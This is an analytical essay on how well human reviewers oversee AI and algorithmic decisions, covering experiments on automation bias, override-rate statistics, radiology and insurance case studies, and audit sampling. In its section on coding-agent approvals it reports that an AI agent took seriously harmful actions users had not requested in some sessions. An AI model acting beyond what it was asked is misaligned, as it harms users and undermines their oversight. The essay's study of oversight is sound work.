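*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The overall average obscures a large difference between cases where people alone did better than the AI alone and cases where the AI did better. In the first group, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, while in the second it fell short of the AI by 0.54.

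One of the studies they cite used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for three tasks. The table shows two of those tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI (in signal detection theory, they have greater sensitivity). For example, people who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for judging when the AI was wrong about one.

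Combinations showed a performance loss on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but not on creative work such as writing or making images. In almost all of the experiments, the AI gave its input and a person made the final choice. Most joint decisions work the same way, so the poor average result is directly relevant to them.

As AI improves, there will be fewer tasks on which the person starts out better. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, argued from this pattern that doctors who oversee a consistently better AI could make care worse. That extrapolation is reasonable for accuracy on well-defined diagnoses, but it applies less to a sudden malfunction, because the AI is then no longer better than the doctor.

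The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, on generative AI, drew on an almost entirely new set of studies. It found a larger average shortfall than the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so the problem may not have grown. Combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better than other combinations, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. The 2024 analysis contained only three experiments of this kind. The newer finding is exploratory, and other features of those tasks may have made it easier to combine people and AI.

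Some AI help improves people's accuracy mainly on items the AI already gets right, where it adds little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined the 122 test items on which the AI was least confident, which are the ones a system would pass to a person. One form of help, called top-2 assistance, raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on items the AI had got right. On items the AI had got wrong, the only ones where a person can improve on it, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

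### Comparing the remedies

Asking people to judge first has now failed in more than one trial. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors used a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis of a case with theirs and criticised both. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

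The order of answering also affected the AI. In a sample of cases in which the doctor had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's from the doctor. Among doctors who followed the instructions, judging first added 92 seconds to a case, or about 15%. The extra time may be worthwhile if judging first keeps doctors' diagnostic skills from fading, but neither of the two trials measured whether it does.

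Evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, they made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 update, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for such differences in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis were told the correct answer after each case. With both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, although the margin of error includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse.

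This makes sense, because a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and people need to see results to learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 of the results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment in the set assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to provide because it requires knowing the correct answer. A hospital could let radiologists practise on old scans with known outcomes, but an employer doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

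Making an AI's work easier to follow can also increase reviewers' confidence without improving their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. People using an ordinary log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident but no more accurate, so they would probably call the display a success if their organisation surveyed them.

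Warnings seem to work better when they concern a particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with 72 doctors who had AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's overall benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a percentage rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three AI models of different families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

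The trial can't show which cue helped. The general accuracy figure seems less likely to have helped, since a similar figure may have encouraged participants in the heart-sound experiment to doubt themselves. The traffic light is more than a nudge, because it gives the doctor three further opinions on the case. The trial may also have been an easy test of the traffic light, because the researchers chose known errors, which other models may catch more readily than mistakes that several models share.

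*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives independent support for case-by-case signals. It compared AI systems that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference. The better the separation, the more often people and AI together outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. If the trend is a straight line, going from useless confidence scores to perfect ones would add about 10 percentage points.

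General warnings look much weaker. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals warned that their generic AI could discriminate followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. No group used the generic AI without a warning, so the warning may have had some effect. But it clearly didn't stop the bias, which is a bad sign for any provider hoping to meet the AI Act's automation bias clause with a warning in the manual.

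The effect of training is hard to judge from Qazi's trials because every doctor in them was trained. The trials show that doctors with 20 hours of training can still be misled by bad advice, but untrained doctors might have done worse. The second trial shows that case-specific cues can help doctors who already have the training.

The evidence on accountability is thinner. None of these trials randomly assigned some reviewers, and not others, to answer for their decisions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis in which explanations reduced overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when using them was easier than doing the task unaided and people had an incentive to examine the output. This suggests that holding reviewers accountable may help if they also have the means to check the output. Without those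 means, accountability may only teach them to document their approvals more carefully.

| Remedy | Result in these experiments | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI | No overall gain in accuracy (Schlicker and colleagues; Everett and colleagues) | About 90 seconds more per diagnostic case |
| Explanations alone | Mixed; below the better performer when people got no feedback (Berger and colleagues) | Reading time, and possibly false confidence |
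| Explanations with feedback | Probably better, but nobody assigned feedback at random (Berger and colleagues) | Ground truth soon after each decision |
| General warning of bias | Users still followed the biased AI as often as others followed the fair one (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Almost nothing |
| Warning on each case | 7.6 points higher, together with a general accuracy figure (Qazi and colleagues) | Several more AI models for every case |
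| Training | Trained doctors still lost 14 points to bad advice; no untrained group | 20 hours per person |
| Accountability | No direct test | Depends on the scheme |

Warnings on individual cases are probably the best choice for an organisation that can adopt only one of these measures. The only direct evidence is one trial with 72 people, so the organisation should test the warnings on its own reviewers. It should count both the errors the warnings help reviewers catch and the correct outputs the warnings lead them to change wrongly.

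### What short tasks can't show

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most workplaces. Half of the AI's outputs were wrong in the heart-sound study, as were half of the recommendations that Qazi's team gave to the misled doctors. Experimenters include so many errors because a study with a 2% error rate would need hundreds of cases per person to measure a catch rate. People who see errors constantly have more reason to be suspicious, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. A catch rate of 58% in a laboratory could therefore greatly overstate the rate in a screening clinic.

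Other differences have the opposite effect. Participants in the heart-sound study couldn't examine the patient, check the blood pressure or ask a colleague. A doctor who could do these things might have caught more of the errors, although one with a full waiting room might have caught fewer. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

Short sessions also provide little evidence of what people learn. In the typical experiment that Berger and colleagues reviewed, each person worked through about 30 cases in one sitting, without practice or feedback. In three studies with sufficiently detailed data, participants learned to follow the better-performing AI over time when they had useful information about it. Longer use can also do harm. Spatola reports that people who got direct answers from an AI, rather than help with thinking the problem through, came to rely on it more and later missed even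 obvious errors. An organisation that sees good results in a one-day pilot could therefore see poor ones a year later.

Accuracy on the AI's own task may be the wrong thing to measure. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual measures, including trust, reliance and performance on that task, often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians. For example, the accuracy of the cardiologists who read heart ultrasounds barely changed with AI, but the AI cut their reading time by 24%, from 6.0 to 4.5 minutes, and improved their decisions about which patients to refer for further tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and stand-in measures, which disconnects them from the work overseers do.

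Trials in working clinics can give different results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a randomised trial of an AI system that assisted real medical consultations. To check whether doctors had simply adopted the AI's assessments, the researchers compared notes written with and without its help. They couldn't reliably distinguish the two groups by their diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the AI wholesale. But the comparison covered ordinary consultations rather than cases with known AI errors, so it can't show how many errors those doctors would have caught.

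## What records of deployed systems show

Organisations that use AI already hold records of real decisions, including what the system recommended, what the reviewer did and often how long the review took. These records cover thousands of ordinary cases at realistic error rates, which few laboratory experiments can offer. But most of them don't show what the correct decision was, and without that information the override rate, the easiest statistic to calculate, means very little.

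### What an override rate leaves out

With p, d and f again standing for the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate,

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

An organisation that knows only the override rate can't work out the AI's error rate, the share of errors reviewers catch, or the share of correct outputs they wrongly change. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers in 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. One reviewer catches 90% of the errors and wrongly changes 0.2% of the correct outputs. Another overrides 2% of outputs at random without opening a file. Both reviewers override about 200 cases.

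| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| Random | 2% | 4 | 196 | 392 |

The AI alone would have made 200 errors. The careful reviewer easily meets the break-even condition and the random reviewer fails it, but a manager who saw only their override rates would judge the two equally good.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the careful reviewer's override rate rises from 2% to 3%, the AI's error rate may have gone up to 3.1%, or the reviewer may have started wrongly changing 1.2% of correct outputs. The manager should fix the AI in the first case and talk to the reviewer in the second.

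An override rate is more useful if the organisation has measured the AI's error rate separately. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewers who override 0.5% of its outputs catch at most a quarter of its errors. If they override 10%, they are changing correct outputs in at least 8% of all cases.

Management targets can also determine how often staff agree with an algorithm. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, set a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Close agreement with the algorithm would therefore reflect the target, whatever staff thought of the projections.

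### Lung clots at Northwell

Some hospitals also ask experts to settle disagreements between the AI and the reviewer. In the study that the World Economic Forum cited, Goldberg-Stein and colleagues (2026) examined 32,501 CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The scans came from Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. An AI tool flagged suspected clots, and radiologists who could see its results wrote the reports. According to RT Magazine, the radiologist and the AI disagreed on about 2% of the scans, and specialist chest radiologists judged the radiologist right in 88.7% of those disagreements.

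DOTmed reports that the experts sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where only the AI had reported a clot, and in 89.8% of cases where only the radiologist had. These percentages and the 483 clots that only radiologists found can be used to estimate the number of cases.

| Who reported a clot | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 180 | 154 | 26 |
| Only the radiologist | 538 | 483 | 55 |

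If the experts were right, the radiologists corrected 637 of the AI's errors and introduced 81 new ones, or almost eight corrections for each new error. Their false override rate was about 0.25%. This is good evidence that their overrides improved the results.

The records don't show what share of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because the experts reviewed only the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. When both miss a clot, nothing in the records prompts anyone to look again. The radiologists caught 95% of the AI's errors if 0.1% of the nearly 31,800 agreed cases were wrong, but 67% if 1% were wrong.

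The study's headline figure is that radiologists working with the AI detected 99.2% of clots. The 26 known misses, out of roughly 3,200 confirmed clots, make up all of the remaining 0.8%, so the figure seems to assume that the radiologists and the AI never missed the same clot.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than if the radiologists had read the scans without the AI. When a radiologist defers to a wrong output, the case counts as an agreement, and the experts don't review the error. If radiologists defer mainly when they are unsure, the remaining disagreements will be the ones where they are most confident and most often right. A hospital could then find that its radiologists are right in a growing share of disagreements even though they are catching fewer errors.

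An earlier account of the same scans gave a different share. Carey (2024), in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reported a conference presentation's finding that the radiologists were right in 77% of 708 disagreements. In that account, the AI alone had found about 3% of all confirmed clots, compared with under 1% in the later one. The agreement rates for flagged and unflagged scans also changed, so the researchers had probably reclassified some scans as well as revising the experts' verdicts. Both accounts favour the radiologists, but the number of clots they are known to have missed is more than three times as high in the earlier one.

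Disagreement rates also depend heavily on the tool and on what counts as a disagreement. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared radiologists' reports with the output of an AI that finds and measures small growths in the lungs. The two differed on 84% of 650 scans, where a difference in size or location was enough to count. An experienced radiologist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report in all but two cases. But that radiologist could see both the report and the AI's output, which may have made it easier to side with a colleague.

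### Why radiologists stopped rejecting flags

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists for longer. It covered 117,063 scans for lung clots at a large American academic health system, including 62,915 done after the health system introduced an AI tool. Its eight sites adopted the tool at different times between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year of use and 12% by the second year, after which the rate levelled off.

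The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less willing to contradict it. Either explanation fits a drop in rejections from 30 to 12 per 100 flagged scans. If 12 of the 100 flags were false alarms, the radiologists could at first have rejected those 12 along with 18 real clots, and later have rejected only the false alarms. If 30 were false alarms, they could have rejected all 30 at first and only 12 later. Then 18 patients would have received a false diagnosis, and probably blood thinners they didn't need.

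Some of the evidence suggests that radiologists were learning. Throughout the period, they found a clot in 2–3% of scans where the AI reported none. If they had stopped reading the scans, that rate should have fallen too. But they could have read every scan carefully and still hesitated to reject a flag. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that radiologists may worry about legal liability, and a missed clot would be hard to defend if the AI had flagged it.

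The trend among the most sceptical radiologists differed from the average. The 5% who rejected flags most often rejected at least 65% of them at the start, at least 30% in year two and at least 50% by year five. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much before coming to judge more independently. However, the 5% were not necessarily the same people each year, and staff changes could explain part of both this trend and the average one.

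The death rate among patients stayed about the same after the AI was introduced. That is reassuring, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because any effect on deaths would have been easy to miss. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so the fall in rejections changed the diagnosis in only about 2% of all scans.

Later scans don't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right either. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, presumably because their doctors were worried about them. Among patients whose AI flag the radiologist had rejected, both the radiologist and the AI found a clot on the second scan in 31%. But the published percentages fit a group of only 26 patients, and some of the clots may have formed after the first scan. Treatment can also dissolve a real clot before the second scan.

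The Northwell experts upheld most rejections of AI flags, which makes it harder to assume that the first-year rejections here were mostly mistakes. But Northwell's radiologists rejected only about 6% of flags, presumably the most obvious false alarms. The best test would be for experts to reread a few hundred flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's answer or the original report. Until then, learning and deference are both plausible, and both may well have occurred.

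The software also logged whether radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's highlighted image. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of flags agreed with 81% of the flags, as did those who hovered over about 45%. Those in between, at 26%, agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered least bypassed the tool, while those who hovered most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, two groups with the same override rate worked in very different ways. The log can't confirm this, because a radiologist can inspect the scan thoroughly without touching the alert.

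Rates for individual radiologists need particular caution because each radiologist gets few flags. A radiologist with the median workload reads 5.4 of these scans a month and gets only about seven flags a year. Someone with a 12% chance of rejecting each of those flags would still have a 41% chance of rejecting none. So although the median radiologist rejected no flags in a year by the end of the study, that doesn't establish rubber-stamping.

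### How long reviewers take

Time records can show that nobody reviewed a case. The best-known example is PxDx, a system the American health insurer Cigna uses to compare the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 at a time in about ten seconds.

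At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about one working week at the average speed.

Cigna (2023) responded that media reports had misrepresented the process. It describes PxDx as simple code-matching that involves no AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and Cigna's medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. It also says that patients have already had their treatment and that their doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code.

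PxDx raises the same oversight problem whether or not it counts as AI, because a person signs off the software's output. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to read a patient's file, so the time records undermine any claim that a doctor's judgement made the denials more accurate. The denials may still have been correct, since a matching rule can give the right answer without a doctor's review.

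Appeals are a poor substitute for checking the decisions. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs in the lawsuit over naviHealth's algorithm allege that about 90% of challenged denials were reversed but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong.

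Patients sued Cigna in 2023 over its use of an algorithm, PxDx, to deny insurance claims. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to go ahead in March 2025. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the legal claims for the denied benefits themselves but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Three plaintiffs dropped out because PxDx hadn't processed their insurance claims.

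The ruling dealt only with whether the allegations were plausible enough to proceed. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained (*Joint Stipulation*, US District Court, Eastern District of California, 2026), and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The schedule both sides proposed gives Cigna until January 2027 to oppose the request.

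Recording how long reviews take can make them worse if managers use the records to reward speed. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe how Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said she was finding mistakes in files prepared by nurses, such as the wrong patient or body part, and that her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. A manager who looked only at minutes per case would have counted the time Day spent correcting this mistake against her.

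### Approving what a coding agent does

AI agents produce similar records when they ask for permission to act. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed.

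Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It may be right, but attentive users could have produced the same rate if at least 97% of the requests were harmless. The comparison with plans gives some support to Anthropic's reading, though people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a long plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. Anthropic had to insert dangerous commands in a separate test to find out whether users were paying attention.

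The approval rate also omits actions users had approved in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. If users keep adding rules for safe commands, the remaining requests will be riskier on average, and the approval rate could fall even if nobody becomes more careful.

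Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (the periods between the agent starting and stopping work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

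This interpretation is reasonable, and approval records alone would not have shown the change. But not every interruption is oversight in the sense of preventing harm. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the agent unhelpful may also have stopped using it before they became experienced users.

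Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in "auto mode", where another AI model checks the actions. However, users had chosen their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic also presented these figures while explaining its decision to make auto mode the default. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that manual approval is safer, but it can't show that switching modes would cut harm by more than half.

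### Overrides that helped and overrides that hurt

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers unusually clear evidence about when people override a risk score. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

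The staff had information that the faulty score didn't reflect, since they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. Few of the doctors in the experiments on failing AI had a comparable second source. But the study measured staff decisions against the corrected score, so it shows that staff compensated for a technical fault, not that they identified the children in danger.

In a later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose reports led to an investigation. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The difference shows that staff did more than copy the score, but it doesn't prove that the county investigated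 the right families.

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial have a worse record. Their decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) used the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. This let them estimate whether each judge's overrides led to more or less misconduct than following the algorithm would have at the same release rate.

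Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found some signs that these judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. Banning overrides would probably improve a court's average result, but the court would lose the better decisions its best judges make. A court couldn't identify those judges from their override rates alone.

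Overrides can also bring back a bias that a recommendation might have reduced. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines bail decisions in Kentucky after the state made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override that default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

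The Allegheny staff were responding to faulty scores, often with the correct information in front of them, whereas the judges were mostly trying to improve on an algorithm that worked as designed. The judges also seldom learned whether a past decision had been right. Neither case shows that people in general are good or bad at overriding AI.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Prolonged use of AI might also make people worse at the task they are supposed to check. Most of the evidence for this is indirect, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured it in practising doctors. The study used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

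After the AI tool was introduced, doctors used it in some colonoscopies and not in others, assigned at random by examination date. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

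| Period | AI used | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool may become less attentive when they work without it.

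Critics replied that other things had changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so heavier workloads might explain the decline. The patients in the two periods could also have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments didn't capture. The random dates make the comparison between colonoscopies with and without AI after its introduction fairly trustworthy. But the claim about skill depends on comparing the periods before and after the introduction, and the random dates don't make that comparison more reliable.

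The last row of the table partly supports the critics. Doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although such tools have usually increased detection in trials. Either the doctors had lost more skill in three months than the AI could make up for, or something else made adenomas harder to find or less common in the second period. Three months seems short for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though habits of attention might change that quickly.

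The study is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose. A stronger design would introduce the tool at some centres earlier than at others and compare unaided detection across centres in the same months. If detection fell only where doctors had used AI, workload and season would be much less likely explanations.

A loss of skill among doctors may not show up in a hospital's ordinary records. A doctor who notices fewer of the AI's mistakes will override it less often, and the hospital could easily mistake the drop in overrides for an improvement in the AI.

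### Logs worth keeping

Most systems already record the AI's output and the final decision. A few further logs would resolve many of the ambiguities in these studies.

| Log | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact output the reviewer saw, the inputs behind it and the software version | Whether a change in overrides began with the AI or the reviewer |
| The reviewer's own answer before seeing the AI's, in at least some cases | Whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind, and whether unaided skill is holding up |
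| What the reviewer opened and for how long, case by case | Whether a real review was possible |
| Actions approved in advance by a rule or in a batch | How many decisions never received individual attention |
| The reason for each override, and any approval it needed | Whether reviewers use information the AI lacks |
| Workload, targets and penalties at the time | Whether reviewers had the time and freedom to disagree |
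| What happened afterwards, linked to the original case | Who was right, where the outcome can show it |
| Expert verdicts on disagreements and on a random sample of agreed cases | The catch rate and the false override rate |

Because Allegheny County saved the scores its staff had seen, and not only their final decisions, researchers could recalculate the scores and compare the two sets. If Northwell's experts had also read a random sample of the scans on which its radiologists and the AI agreed, the hospital could have estimated how many clots both had missed.

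Some of these logs take little work to keep, because the software can save versions, outputs and time stamps automatically. Asking reviewers to answer first takes time, so a hospital might do it for one case in 20. To keep the paperwork from discouraging overrides, the software could offer a short list of reasons and also ask for a reason after a random selection of approvals.

An organisation that can add only one kind of record should choose expert verdicts, and from the start these should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. The organisation can use the other logs to work out why a reviewer misses errors, but without the verdicts as ground truth it won't know how many errors there were.

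## What sample audits of human work can show

Employers mostly rely on sample audits of their staff, judging all of a person's work from a selected fraction of cases. For example, a supervisor scores a few of an operator's calls, or a senior colleague rereads a few files or scans. Hardoon complains about this practice.

Sample audits usually cover a small fraction of the work. In Call Centre Helper's *Determining the Right Number of Calls Analysed*, several people who work in call centres put the norm at four to eight calls per operator a month. Others check far more, and one doubts that the industry has an agreed figure. An operator who takes 50 calls a day handles about 1,000 in a month of 20 working days, so an audit of six covers 0.6% of them. Government audits can cover even less. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) report in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence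 to chance* that US officials reviewed 45,467 food-assistance cases in the 2023 fiscal year, about 0.2% of the 22.2 million households.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an operator takes about 1,000 calls a month and 1% of them contain a serious error, such as dangerous advice. If a supervisor audits five calls and each is an independent draw, the chance of finding no serious error is 0.99⁵, or 95%, even though the operator makes about ten a month.

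Much worse operators can have clean records too. To find out how much worse, a statistician looks for the highest error rate p at which n clean cases in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If the supervisor checks five cases and finds no serious errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the operator gets at most 45% of calls seriously wrong. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases with no serious errors. At six calls a month, that would take more than four years, and by then the operator may work quite differently.

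The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. After n clean cases, the error rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation reduces to n × p ≈ 3. The shortcut is inaccurate for five cases but good enough from about 30.

| Clean cases in a row | Highest error rate still plausible | Rule of three | Chance of such a record if 1% of cases are wrong |
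|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% |

An auditor who finds an error in a small sample doesn't learn much about the operator's error rate either. If one of five sampled calls is bad, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.5% to 72%.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because real cases aren't fully independent. An operator who has misunderstood the refund rules will make clusters of mistakes when customers ask about refunds. A reviewer therefore learns less from five calls on one afternoon than from five spread over the month.

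### What small samples are good for

Checking five calls per operator can give a good estimate of a whole team's error rate. With 100 operators, the supervisor has 500 calls, and if 5% of them contain an error, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. A contributor to Call Centre Helper says that about 400 randomly chosen calls are enough to assess a centre, but that the same reasoning doesn't apply to individual operators.

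Suppose all 100 operators are equally good and each makes an error in 5% of calls. If five of each operator's calls are audited, about 77 operators will have no errors, 20 will have one, and two or three will have at least two. A manager who ranks them will see an apparent error rate of 40% for some operators and zero for most, though the differences are due entirely to chance.

Real differences are also easy to miss. If one operator errs in 2% of calls and another in 10%, an audit of five calls from each will find more errors for the worse operator only 38% of the time. The two will tie 56% of the time, and the better operator will look worse the remaining 6% of the time. A bonus or dismissal based on such a comparison depends largely on chance.

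Small samples can still deter deliberate misconduct if staff can't predict which cases the supervisor will choose. If a supervisor audits six calls a month, an operator who cuts corners in one call out of ten has a 47% chance of being caught within a month and an 85% chance within three. The same audit would catch a problem that affects 1% of calls in only about 6% of months. Small samples can also support coaching, because a supervisor and an operator can learn a good deal from reviewing one bad call together, whether or not it was typical.

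### Choosing the cases

In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection. This is the easiest way to get an unbiased average, but auditors often choose cases that are convenient to review instead. Select Statistics' *Using Statistical Sampling for Monitoring Call Centre Quality* warns against auditing only calls made during office hours, because people who ring at other times may have different problems. Calls may also go worse near the end of a shift, which a supervisor who listens only in the morning would miss.

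Risk-based sampling concentrates on the cases most likely to be wrong or to do harm. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* recommends that insurers review more cases after a model change, a spike in overrides or a run of complaints. Risk-based sampling finds more errors per hour of auditing, but an auditor who looks only at complaints can't work out the overall error rate and misses errors that nobody complains about.

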